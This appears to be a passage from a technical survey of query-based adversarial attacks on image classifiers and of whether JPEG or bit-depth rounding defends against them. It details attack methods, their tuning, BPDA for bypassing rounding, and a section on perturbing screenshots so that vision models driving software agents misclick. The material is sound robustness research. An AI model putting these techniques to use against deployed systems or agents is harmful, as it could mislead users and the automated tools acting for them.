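In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues treat the boundary attack as a sampling procedure whose noise the attacker can choose. They replace the pixel noise with Perlin noise, which computer-graphics programmers use to make natural-looking textures. To generate it, they assign random slopes to the points of a coarse grid and interpolate smoothly between them. Reshuffling a list of 256 numbers gives a new pattern for each guess.

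Unlike LF-BA's cosine noise, Perlin noise has no sharp cut-off. Most of its energy is near the frequency set by the grid, but some is at higher frequencies. Brunner and colleagues expected the two kinds of noise to look very similar but did not compare them experimentally.

They also tested two other ways to bias the noise. One multiplies the noise, pixel by pixel, by the absolute difference between the current and original images, so the attack makes larger changes where the two still differ. The other adds the gradient of a substitute network, after removing the component along the line between the two images.

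The test was a targeted attack on an Inception-v3 network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each run started from the most similar picture of the target class. A run counted as a success if the L2 distance fell below 25.89, which for these larger images is an MSE of 0.0025, two and a half times Guo and colleagues' threshold.

| Bias in the noise | Success after 5,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
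|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% |
| Difference mask | 22% | 44% |
| Substitute gradient | 19% | 38% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

Perlin noise helped most on its own, raising the success rate by 24 percentage points. The mask alone raised it by 11 points, and the two together raised it by 47. The combined noise is less smooth than plain Perlin noise, however, because the mask has the edges and fine detail of the difference image.

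Brunner and colleagues also entered a 2018 competition in which attacks had 1,000 queries per image against the five best defended networks. The images were 64 by 64 pixels. An attack that guessed random perturbations and shrank them after each success reached a median L2 distance of 11.15 with pixel noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. According to other entrants, most of the winning defences used adversarial training. The result therefore agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to smooth perturbations, and this attack used no gradients.

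The experiments did not include quantised inputs, but the step sizes allow a rough prediction. The orthogonal step is 0.05 of the distance to the original, a quarter of LF-BA's. At an MSE of 0.0025, this step changes a typical value by about 0.6 grey levels. If the noise is as smooth as LF-BA's at $r = 1/8$, the step would change the average of about 40 per cent of the blocks in a grey image after JPEG compression at quality 75. With 3-bit rounding, the intended change would be only slightly larger than the rounding error at the same frequencies. The attack should therefore make progress at this distance, but less reliably than LF-BA, and it should slow down as it gets closer to the original.

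Its rule for adjusting the steps may help. The steps return to full length after a success or after 50 failures in a row, so the attack regularly retries longer steps, which may carry it past a corner.

### HopSkipJump's probes

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues that also learns from failed guesses, has three stages in each iteration.

1. A binary search along the line to the original image brings the current image $z$ very close to the decision boundary.
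2. The attack adds $B$ short random perturbations to $z$, one at a time, and records the labels. These perturbations are its probes. It uses 100 probes at first and increases the number with the square root of the iteration count.
3. The attack combines the labels into an estimate of the boundary's normal and moves in that direction. At iteration $k$, it first tries a step of $R/\sqrt{k}$, where $R$ is the distance to the original, and halves it until the image is adversarial.

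Let $u_b$ be the direction of the $b$-th probe, a random unit vector, and let $\phi_b$ be 1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it is not. With $\bar\phi$ as the average of the $\phi_b$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b .$$

Directions that make the image adversarial get a positive weight, and directions that restore the original label get a negative one. When the weighted directions are added together, their random parts largely cancel, leaving a vector tilted towards the normal to the decision boundary.

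Long probes bias the estimate when the boundary is curved. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the square of the probe length times the number of pixel values $N$, so they recommend a probe length of $R/N$. For an ImageNet picture at the usual success threshold, such a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00005 grey levels.

With 3-bit rounding and values spread evenly between thresholds, a probe this short moves an average of 0.18 values out of 150,528 across a threshold, and about five probes in six move none.

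The binary search makes one value an exception. The label changes only at a cell wall, so the search normally ends with a single value just past its threshold. About half of the probes push that value back across the threshold and restore the original label. The attacker sees an even mix of labels, as at a flat boundary, but the labels depend almost entirely on the noise in that one value. The estimate therefore approximates the normal of the cell wall, which is the direction in which only that value changes.

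Moving along such an estimate still helps somewhat, because it pushes the critical value further past its threshold. The next binary search can then bring the whole image slightly closer to the original before another value becomes critical. By repeating this, the attack can approach the corner of the current cell nearest to the original. However, this process handles the critical values one at a time and gives no information about whether a different cell would allow a closer adversarial image.

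Progress is also slow on large images. With 100 probes on ImageNet, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal averages about 0.02, so most of each step goes in irrelevant directions. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the same number of probes gives about 0.29.

The situation is worse if the attacker can submit only eight-bit files. If the current image already consists of whole-number values, rounding removes every probe. All the labels are then identical, each $\phi_b$ equals $\bar\phi$, and the estimate is zero.

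### Black-and-white digits

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump and the boundary attack on a classifier with very coarse rounding. The classifier turned every pixel of an MNIST digit black or white, then passed the result to a random forest, which is made of many decision trees. With the rounding threshold at the middle of the range, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the boundary attack had reached only 5 after 25,000.

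On an ordinary neural network for the same digits, the two attacks were almost level after 20,000 queries, at 1.48 for HopSkipJump and 1.50 for the boundary attack. The discontinuous classifier therefore probably caused the gap on the rounded digits, though the change from a network to a forest may also have contributed. HopSkipJump worked without a smooth boundary, at least on images with few pixels, which limits Guo and colleagues' argument that an attack needs one.

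The researchers also lowered the threshold to a tenth of the range. About 96 per cent of HopSkipJump's adversarial images were then within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. Much of the difference arises because a fully black pixel needs a smaller change to turn white. At the middle threshold, each pixel needs a change of 0.5, so an attacker can turn 36 pixels white within a distance of 3. At the lower threshold, each needs a change of 0.1, so an attacker could turn all 784 pixels white within a distance of 2.8.

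### Longer probes on rounded photographs

If short probes are the problem, longer ones should help on rounded photographs and make little difference elsewhere. Sitawarin and colleagues report the measurements needed to check this. When tuning HopSkipJump, they varied a setting called $\gamma$, which they describe as the update step size. In the Foolbox code they used, $\gamma$ sets the precision of the binary search, which in turn sets the probe length to $\gamma R/N$.

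The table gives the average L2 distance after 5,000 queries for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18. The probe lengths are for 224 by 224 pixel images. The images in the cropping test were slightly larger, so the probes were somewhat shorter relative to the distance.

| $\gamma$ | Probe length relative to $R$ | Cropping, no coarse rounding | 4 bits per value | JPEG, quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
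| 10 (default) | 0.007% | 4.4 | 32.3 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 4.4 | 29.8 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.2 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 4.2 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 66% | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.2 |

With cropping, the default setting is almost as good as any other, and the longest probes make the attack worse. With either kind of rounding, longer probes reduce the distance by more than two thirds. At the success threshold, a default probe would move about four values across a 4-bit threshold, whereas the longest would move roughly 38,000. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the pixel-noise boundary attack a longer orthogonal step, but the improvement here is larger.

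HopSkipJump made this progress with ordinary pixel noise. At 4 bits, its best average L2 distance was 9.7, below the usual success threshold of 12.27. An attack can therefore get past rounding without searching low frequencies. It can use long probes and average many labels, so that the rounding errors of different probes partly cancel. Rounding still made HopSkipJump less effective, since its best average distance without preprocessing was 3.6.

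Even ordinary eight-bit rounding severely hindered the default attack, which ended at an average distance of 29.1, compared with 5.0 after tuning. An experimenter who used the default settings could easily mistake the rounding in a normal image file for a strong defence.

### Smooth probes in QEBA

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept HopSkipJump's three stages but drew the probes from a smaller space. They compared three ways to choose it:

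- QEBA-S draws a small noise image and enlarges it by interpolation.
- QEBA-F draws coefficients for the lowest DCT frequencies, as LF-BA does.
- QEBA-I learns common directions from the gradients of five other networks, computed on 280,000 images.

Each space had 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. For QEBA-F this corresponds to a frequency ratio of 1/4.

Li and colleagues derive how much a smaller space can improve the estimate. For very short probes on a smooth boundary, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

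$$0.8\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the smaller space and $\rho$ is the length of the gradient's projection onto that space, relative to the whole gradient. (The derivation assumes that the probes are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random directions in a large space.) As in the flat-boundary estimate for LF-BA, where $s$ is the square of $\rho$, a randomly chosen space brings no benefit.

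The researchers found that $\rho$ could reach 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. They state that with 100 probes this raises the cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04. A $\rho$ of 0.5 also means that a quarter of the gradient's squared length lay in the smaller space, whereas the estimate from Guo and colleagues' results was 40 per cent in a space only a quarter of that size. The use of different networks could explain this difference. Guo and colleagues' unrestricted attack may also not have searched thoroughly, which would make the low frequencies look more useful than they are.

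The main experiment used a ResNet-18 and 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, each with an original image and a starting image from the target class. An attack counted as successful if its MSE was below 0.001.

| Source of the probes | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Enlarged noise (QEBA-S) | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low DCT frequencies (QEBA-F) | 42% | 76% | 96% |
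| Learned directions (QEBA-I) | 36% | 74% | 98% |

All three smaller spaces clearly performed better than the full one. They differ from one another by at most three images out of 50, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the cosine transform to simple enlargement. The learned directions took far more preparation, with no visible gain.

These tests did not include coarse rounding, but Li and colleagues encountered eight-bit rounding when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services. Rounding changed each image slightly, so the label the service returned did not correspond to the noise the attack had recorded. They fixed this by rounding each image before submitting it and using the noise that remained after rounding in the estimate. This cannot help when the added noise is so small that rounding removes it.

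Sitawarin and colleagues later ran QEBA on coarsely rounded inputs, using the version that enlarges small noise images. In targeted attacks at 4 bits, the average final L2 distance was 71.8 with probes drawn from all dimensions and 56.4 with the best smooth probes. With JPEG at quality 60, the distances were 64.9 and 52.7. The smooth probes reduced the distance by about a fifth in both cases, compared with about a third when the pipeline only cropped the picture.

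The best noise on rounded inputs was also coarser, with an enlargement factor of 8 in both cases, compared with 4 for cropping. This is consistent with smoother noise surviving rounding better. For QEBA, the researchers tuned the coarseness of the noise but not the length of the probes, which may be why smoothness helped so little. LF-BA combines smooth noise with long steps.

### Attacks based on the boundary's geometry

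GeoDA, which Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2020, also estimates the boundary's normal from the labels of random probes. It treats the boundary as locally flat, so the nearest adversarial image should lie along the normal from the original image. The attack searches along that line, finds a new boundary point and repeats the estimate there. Drawing the probes from low DCT frequencies improves the estimate for the same reason as in QEBA-F. Cells cause the same problem as in HopSkipJump, because with short probes the attack can estimate the normal of a cell wall instead of the direction in which the network is vulnerable.

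SurFree, published by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer in 2021, does without an estimate of the normal. It picks a random direction, usually from low DCT frequencies, and searches the plane that contains this direction and the line between the original and current images. If the boundary is flat, the closest adversarial image in that plane lies on a circle whose diameter is the line between the two images. A point on the circle, seen from the original at an angle $\theta$ to the current image, is at a distance

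$$R' = R\cos\theta .$$

The attack tries various angles in both directions and refines the best one. A turn of 11.5 degrees moves the current image by a fifth of its distance to the original, as much as LF-BA's orthogonal step. Rounding should therefore have little effect on the larger turns, although the final refinements could waste queries on images that round to the same values.

The Triangle Attack of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also works in a plane that it chooses with the help of low DCT frequencies. The original image, the current image and the next candidate form a triangle. If $\beta$ is the angle at the original and $\alpha$ the angle at the current image, the law of sines gives the candidate's distance from the original:

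$$R' = R\,\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin(\alpha+\beta)} .$$

The candidate is closer than the current image when $2\alpha + \beta$ is less than 180 degrees. The attack adjusts the angles depending on whether its candidates are adversarial. As with SurFree, each query can move the image a long way, so a cell is an obstacle mainly once the angles are small.

FastDrop removes high-frequency content from the image instead of adding noise. Removing a coefficient always changes its quantised value if it is large enough to survive JPEG compression, but makes no difference to the network if the encoder would have rounded it to zero anyway. The attack could therefore waste queries on weak details, but it should not suffer the gradual loss of signal that affects small random noise. Under bit-depth reduction, removing a pattern changes many pixel values by different amounts, and the effect depends on how many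 cross a threshold.

### An attacker who knows the transformation

All the attacks described so far can run without any knowledge of the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues designed attacks that use this knowledge to avoid wasting queries. If the pipeline crops or shrinks the picture, the attacker can attack an image that already has the final size, then compute the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the same cropped or shrunken result.

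This shortcut does not work for rounding, because the attack would still have to search a space of separate grid points. For these cases, the researchers designed the Biased-Gradient Attack. It modifies HopSkipJump or QEBA to use the change that a probe causes after preprocessing. If $t$ is the transformation and $\ell$ the probe length, the estimate uses the direction

$$u'_b = \frac{t(z+\ell u_b)-t(z)}{\lVert t(z+\ell u_b)-t(z)\rVert_2}$$

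in place of $u_b$. The result approximates the gradient with respect to the network's actual input. The attack then uses a differentiable approximation of the rounding or of JPEG to convert this into a direction for the submitted image. At the end, it looks for an image that is closer to the original but still produces nearly the same output after preprocessing.

The researchers also adapted a sampling strategy from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, in which Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) make label-only attacks exploit how a pipeline resizes images. The table compares the methods for untargeted HopSkipJump by average L2 distance after 5,000 queries, using the best settings unless the column is labelled otherwise.

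| Transformation | Unaware, default settings | Unaware, tuned | Adapted scaling method | Biased-Gradient Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per value | 29.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 bits per value | 30.4 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 bits per value | 32.3 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Coarser rounding generally increased the distance for the unaware attack but reduced it for the Biased-Gradient Attack, even to below the 3.6 that HopSkipJump reached without preprocessing. This is probably partly because an attacker who knows about the rounding can use the jumps between rounded values. At 4 bits, moving a value by half a grey level can change the network's input by 17 levels if the value starts close enough to a threshold.

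An attacker who knew the transformation still had to tune the probes. At 4 bits, the Biased-Gradient Attack ended at a distance of 19.2 with the default setting and 3.1 with probes a hundred times as long relative to the distance. At a distance of 3.1, one of the longer probes would make roughly a hundred values jump. The unaware attacker needed far more jumps, presumably because only the informed attacker knows which values jumped.

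More queries did not help an attacker who did not know the transformation catch up with one who did. In targeted QEBA attacks through JPEG at quality 60, run for 50,000 queries, progress levelled off after about 10,000. The version that used knowledge of the JPEG step was only 1.1 times closer to the original after 500 queries but 2.5 times closer beyond 10,000. This knowledge also helped on DeiT3-Small, a transformer from 2022, where it cut the average distance from 95.9 to 48.1.

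Sitawarin and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they write that even the least efficient informed attack beats every uninformed one. This holds in their test of shrinking pictures from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, but not for cropping, where an informed version of Sign-OPT averaged 5.8, worse than uninformed HopSkipJump's 4.2. When preprocessing changes the picture little, the choice of attack still matters more than whether it is informed.

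### Finding out which transformation is in place

An attacker who does not know the preprocessing transformation can try to identify it from labels. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one grey level in a single pixel value but get different labels. The attacker then guesses a transformation and makes larger changes to both images that would not affect the preprocessed output if the guess were correct.

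If the guess is right, the pair keeps its two different labels, but if it is wrong, the changes probably reach the network and push both images to the same side of the boundary. The attacker repeats the test until a wrong guess would very probably have failed. Every transformation has its own set of images that produce the same output, so the attacker can use the cells that obstruct an uninformed attack to help identify the transformation.

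The researchers tried this on publicly hosted ImageNet classifiers, sampling ten for each experiment. Identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took an average of 70 queries. Finding an arbitrary resizing operation took 632, or about 49 if the attacker considered only common sizes. They did not report a test of coarse bit-depth reduction. An attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once per service, so in a long campaign this adds few queries per picture.

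LF-BA chooses its frequency ratio by querying the whole pipeline, so it doesn't need this step and can adapt to a transformation that nobody would have guessed. The informed attack fails to identify a transformation missing from its list of guesses, and it needs a usable approximation of the transformation's gradient.

No experiment compares the two approaches on the same network. In Guo and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, LF-BA's average MSE after 4,000 queries corresponds to an L2 distance of 11.4 for JPEG at quality 75 and 12.3 at 3 bits. With 5,000 queries and a different network, the tuned but uninformed HopSkipJump reached 8.9 for JPEG at quality 80 and 9.7 at 4 bits, and the informed attack reached 2.3 and 3.1. The differences in set-up could easily explain the gap between LF-BA and uninformed HopSkipJump, but they are less likely to explain why the informed attack's distances are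 only about a fifth to a quarter of LF-BA's. This suggests that knowing the transformation reduces the distance more than choosing smooth noise does.

### Searching by rays and by groups of values

Other hard-label attacks, called ray-search attacks, look for the direction from the original image in which the decision boundary is nearest. Sign-OPT changes its current direction slightly and uses a single query to check whether the boundary is nearer in the new direction. It repeats this for many random changes and combines the results into a better direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) aim to make ray search converge in fewer queries.

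Small changes in direction have the same weakness as short probes. Sign-OPT's usual setting changes the direction by about 0.001, which shifts a typical value by 0.008 grey levels at the success threshold. With 3-bit rounding and evenly spread values, only about 27 of the 150,528 values would cross a rounding threshold. Sitawarin and colleagues varied this setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 on images that the pipeline shrank, and the average distance stayed between 24.8 and 25.4. They did not test Sign-OPT with coarse rounding, where the HopSkipJump results suggest the setting would matter much more.

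Liu, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack is one of the methods that reverse signs for whole groups of values. At the success threshold, each reversal moves the affected values about 2,000 times as far as a typical Sign-OPT probe does. If a group consists of neighbouring pixels, the change is also uniform except at the group's edges, so much of it lies at low frequencies. Such an attack would combine large moves with low-frequency changes, the two properties that help LF-BA against rounding, without using a cosine transform. Testing this attack and a ray-search attack on the same JPEG and bit-depth pipelines would show whether the size of the moves matters as much for these newer methods as it does for HopSkipJump.

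## Whether quantising the input makes a classifier robust

Quantisation can protect an image in two ways. It may leave no adversarial image close to the original, in which case the classifier is robust there whatever the attacker does. Or close adversarial images may still exist but the attacker's search misses them, so the protection lasts only until somebody finds a better way to search. An experiment in which one attack stalls is consistent with either case.

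### From a failed attack to a robust classifier

How robust a classifier $h$ is at an original image $x$ with correct label $y$ depends on the distance to the nearest adversarial image:

$$\rho(x) = \min\{D(x,x') : h(x') \neq y\}.$$

Nobody can directly measure $\rho(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest adversarial image, for a large network. Experimenters instead measure $R_A(x)$, the distance from $x$ at which some attack $A$ ends. Since the attack ends at an adversarial image, $\rho(x) \leq R_A(x)$. A small $R_A(x)$ therefore proves that the classifier is not robust at $x$, but a large one does not prove that it is robust, because $\rho(x)$ could have any smaller value.

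Concluding that no adversarial image is close because the attack ended far away assumes that the attack would have found a close one if it existed. This assumption was reasonable for the boundary attack on ordinary networks, where Brendel and colleagues' converged runs ended about as close to the originals as gradient-based attacks did. But those networks received unrounded images, and the attack's step-size rules depend on a boundary that looks flat at close range.

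LF-BA found close adversarial images on the same pipelines where pixel noise had stalled, so the assumption is false for rounded inputs. Lapid and colleagues' score-based attack is even better evidence that such images exist, because it succeeded on nearly every photograph with either kind of rounding. It is still unknown whether such images exist for the photographs on which LF-BA failed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. They suggest running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image. In the notation above, this gives a tighter but still only upper bound, $\rho(x) \leq \min_A R_A(x)$.

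### Gradient masking

The same mistake had already occurred with attacks that use gradients. Some defences, such as defensive distillation, cause gradient masking, which means that they leave an attacker without useful gradients but do not remove the adversarial images.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from the way a defence is built. The defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, change the image or the network at random, or involve so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Rounding is an example of the first cause, because its output is constant inside a cell, where the gradient is zero, and jumps at a cell wall, where the gradient does not exist.

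The boundary attack stalls for a similar reason. A gradient-based attacker can no longer use the slope of the network's output, while for the boundary attacker the success rate of short steps no longer reflects the shape of the boundary. In both cases, adversarial images still exist close to the original.

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make an experimenter suspect masking:

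- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradients find none.
- A much larger permitted perturbation does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one does not raise it to 100 per cent.

For label-only attacks, a similar warning sign would be a result that depends heavily on the step length, as HopSkipJump's did on rounded inputs.

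Gradient masking may still be going unnoticed in recent work. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a fixed smoothing filter, modelled on the electrical connections between cells in the retina, in front of three networks. After training with noisy images, ResNet-50 was 75.7 per cent accurate under the one-step attack FGSM and 83.1 per cent accurate under the iterative attack PGD. Inception-v3 was 79.4 and 85.0 per cent accurate, respectively. If both attacks had the same limit on the perturbation, PGD, the stronger attack, should have reduced accuracy more. Yue and colleagues also report that the filter's advantage disappears if gradients can pass through it during training. Their networks with JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction did much worse, with accuracies of about 20 per cent under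 FGSM and 10 per cent under PGD.

### Passing a gradient through a rounding step

An attacker with full access to the network can get around the missing derivative quite simply. The method of Athalye and colleagues, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), uses the real transformation to compute the network's output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For rounding, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With $t$ for the transformation, $f$ for the network and $\mathcal{L}$ for the quantity the attacker wants to increase, the approximation is

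$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x'))\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_{v}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(v)\big)\Big|_{v = t(x')}.$$

One iteration goes as follows.

1. The attacker rounds the altered image $x'$ and runs the network on the result.
2. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the rounded image, as if the network had no preprocessing.
3. The attacker applies that gradient to the unrounded image $x'$ and keeps the unrounded result.

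An attacker can approximate the derivative of rounding as 1. This is a poor approximation for any single value, because the true derivative is zero almost everywhere. But when values are spread evenly between thresholds, rounding preserves the average change, so a derivative of 1 is correct on average over many pixels and iterations. The attacker also keeps the unrounded image, so steps too small to cross a threshold add up until they cross one.

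In the two-pixel example, the label changes when the received values add up to 280. Both pixels contribute equally to this sum, so the substitute gradient points diagonally upwards. Starting from the original at (100, 100), the attacker raises both pixels together. The received sum stays at 218.6 until both pixels pass 127.5, then jumps to 291.4, which changes the label. This takes the attacker to the corner that the boundary attack missed, 38.9 grey levels from the original.

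The attacker has to keep the real rounding in step 1. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute there too made an attack many times less effective, or useless. Without the real rounding, the attacker would be optimising against an unprotected network and hoping the result survived the rounding, much as attackers did in the early papers on JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

Athalye and colleagues tested Guo, Rana and colleagues' defences on an Inception-v3 network, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with a random target class for each. They used BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Against total variation minimisation and image quilting, they also averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices. They report bypassing each defence separately. For the strongest one, the targeted attack succeeded every time and accuracy fell to zero.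 They give no separate figures for JPEG or bit-depth reduction, but these were among the weaker defences in Guo, Rana and colleagues' tests.

The perturbation's root-mean-square change must be 0.005, as in the summary table, rather than 0.05, as in the text. The text also gives a normalised distance of 0.01, which is the perturbation's length divided by the image's. Since no pixel value exceeds 1, this means the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 0.01. A change of 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels, or an MSE of 0.000025, which is one-fortieth of the usual threshold.

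Thermometer encoding, another defence in the same study, is also a form of rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which levels the value exceeds, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors tested a CIFAR-10 network with their own attack, which could change each value by 8 grey levels, and measured 50 per cent accuracy. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1 per cent with half that change. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80 per cent accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept about 50 per cent.

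These 2018 results established that adversarial images exist for the networks tested. An adversarial image found with full access to a network would also fool it if submitted by an attacker who sees only labels. Whether that attacker could find the image is a separate question, and the relevant evidence comes from LF-BA and the tuned versions of HopSkipJump.

### When rounding does remove adversarial images

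In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether more sophisticated rounding could make classifiers more robust. They treated rounding as replacing each pixel with the nearest value in a list of permitted values, called codewords. Good codewords must be far enough apart that an attacker cannot push a pixel from one to the next, but must also represent the images well enough for the network to recognise them.

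Both are possible if the pixels form tight, well-separated clusters. Suppose the true cluster centres are at least $\Gamma$ apart and every pixel lies within $\Gamma/8$ of its centre. The defender's codewords miss the centres by at most $\nu$, where $\nu < \Gamma/16$, and the attacker may move each pixel by up to $5\nu$. The distance from an attacked pixel to its own codeword is then at most

$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + 5\nu + \nu \;<\; \frac{\Gamma}{8} + \frac{5\Gamma}{16} + \frac{\Gamma}{16} \;=\; \frac{\Gamma}{2},$$

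while every other codeword is more than $\Gamma/2$ away. Rounding therefore returns the same codeword as before the attack. The network only has to cope with the small error $\nu$ in the codewords, instead of a change five times as large.

Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that an attacker could change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image. The colours of CIFAR-10 pixels showed no clear clusters, and with a list of 300 colours, an attacker could make the median image round to about $300^{276}$ different images.

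The researchers did not repeat this pixel analysis for ImageNet, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3-bit rounding, evenly spread values and a limit of 4 grey levels per value, the attacker can move about 22 per cent of values across a rounding threshold. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is about 33,000 values, each of which the attacker can switch independently.

Finer rounding does not help. Chen, Wu and colleagues explain why with a one-pixel image whose range of values is divided into many narrow intervals that belong alternately to class 0 and class 1. If there are few codewords, each covers intervals of both classes, so accuracy is poor. Separating the classes requires codewords so close together that a tiny change takes the pixel from one class to the other. The researchers argue that an ordinary network behaves somewhat like this in many dimensions, because small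 regions with other labels surround most images. The argument is plausible and fits their measurements, but it is not a proof.

The attacks on networks with and without rounding used BPDA with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. The results are for ordinarily trained networks, without retraining.

| Dataset | Levels | Largest change per value | Clean accuracy, before → after rounding | Accuracy under attack, before → after rounding |
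|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 of the range | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 0.1 of the range | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 38.1% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 8 grey levels | 97.4% → 95.1% | 7.8% → 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 grey levels | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1 grey level | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |

On ImageNet, rounding lowered clean accuracy by about six points and raised accuracy under attack by about three. The attack took only a single step, so the accuracies measured under it, with and without rounding, probably overstate what would remain under a thorough attack. A list of 300 colours fitted to the ImageNet pictures raised accuracy under attack a little more, to 34.8 per cent, with clean accuracy at 89.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, retraining the network on images rounded to 8 levels raised accuracy under attack to 28.1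 per cent and brought clean accuracy back up to 92.3 per cent.

For MNIST, Chen, Wu and colleagues could prove robustness as well as test attacks. They listed the codewords that an attacker could reach from each pixel, then ran the network on every combination. If the label is correct for all of them, no attack within the limit can succeed. With changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, this proved 96.4 per cent of the test images safe, slightly more than the best published method at the time. At 0.3 it proved only 4.3 per cent safe, because nearly all the other images had too many combinations to check. The certificate also appears to use an adversarially trained network, so the result is not due to rounding alone. It still proves that $\rho$ exceeds a known distance, which a stalled attack cannot do.

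### JPEG in front of models that operate a screen

Some newer vision models locate buttons and text fields in screenshots so that a software agent can click on them. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround. They had full access to the networks and could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. An untargeted attack succeeded if the click missed the correct element, and a targeted one if it landed on an element the attacker had chosen. They then applied JPEG compression at quality 75, or a Gaussian blur, to the altered screenshots.

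| Model | Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG, quality 75 | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas | Gaussian blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| UGround | None | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| UGround | Gaussian blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

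JPEG may protect OS-Atlas even better than the table suggests. The success rates cover tasks that the model solved without preprocessing, and JPEG alone made it fail on a net 6 per cent or so of those. Some of the remaining 19.6 per cent are therefore probably errors caused by compression rather than the attack.

The blur worked about as well as JPEG, although blurring involves no coarse rounding. This suggests that the perturbations were fragile because the attack had fitted them to one exact version of the input, and that almost any change to the fine detail would have made them fail. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it in the gradient calculation, and BPDA allows the same with JPEG. Ran and Zhao acknowledge that their results "do not establish robustness against an adaptive attack optimized through the preprocessing operation".

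Bit-depth reduction might suit screenshots better than photographs, since many screenshots consist largely of flat areas in a few colours. Codewords fitted to those colours could come closer to meeting Chen, Wu and colleagues' condition. Ran and Zhao did not test this, and a test would need an attack with access to the codewords.

### Does compression bring the decision boundary closer?

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (April 2026) argues that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the label stays correct, so that a perturbation of a given size does more damage. This is nearly the opposite of what the early JPEG papers argued.

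To measure the region, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and made a 61 by 61 grid of altered versions of each, varying the image along the gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They classified every version without JPEG compression and with it, at qualities from 95 down to 10. As compression got stronger, the share of the grid with the correct label fell, and so did the average margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

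This measurement applies JPEG after the alteration, as a defence would, so it bears directly on whether rounding moves the boundary. Its weakness is that the researchers seem to have chosen images that the network classified correctly without compression. Strong compression makes the network misclassify some of these before anyone alters them, which lowers the average even if the region around the other images does not shrink. In the paper's ImageNet results, JPEG alone reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

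In the attack experiments, by contrast, the perturbation comes after compression. The results are mixed:

- **ResNet-18 on ImageNet.** Accuracy under FGSM was 15.5 per cent for uncompressed images and 1.5 per cent for compressed ones. However, the listed default settings allow the attack twice as large a change on compressed images, although the paper describes the limits as identical.
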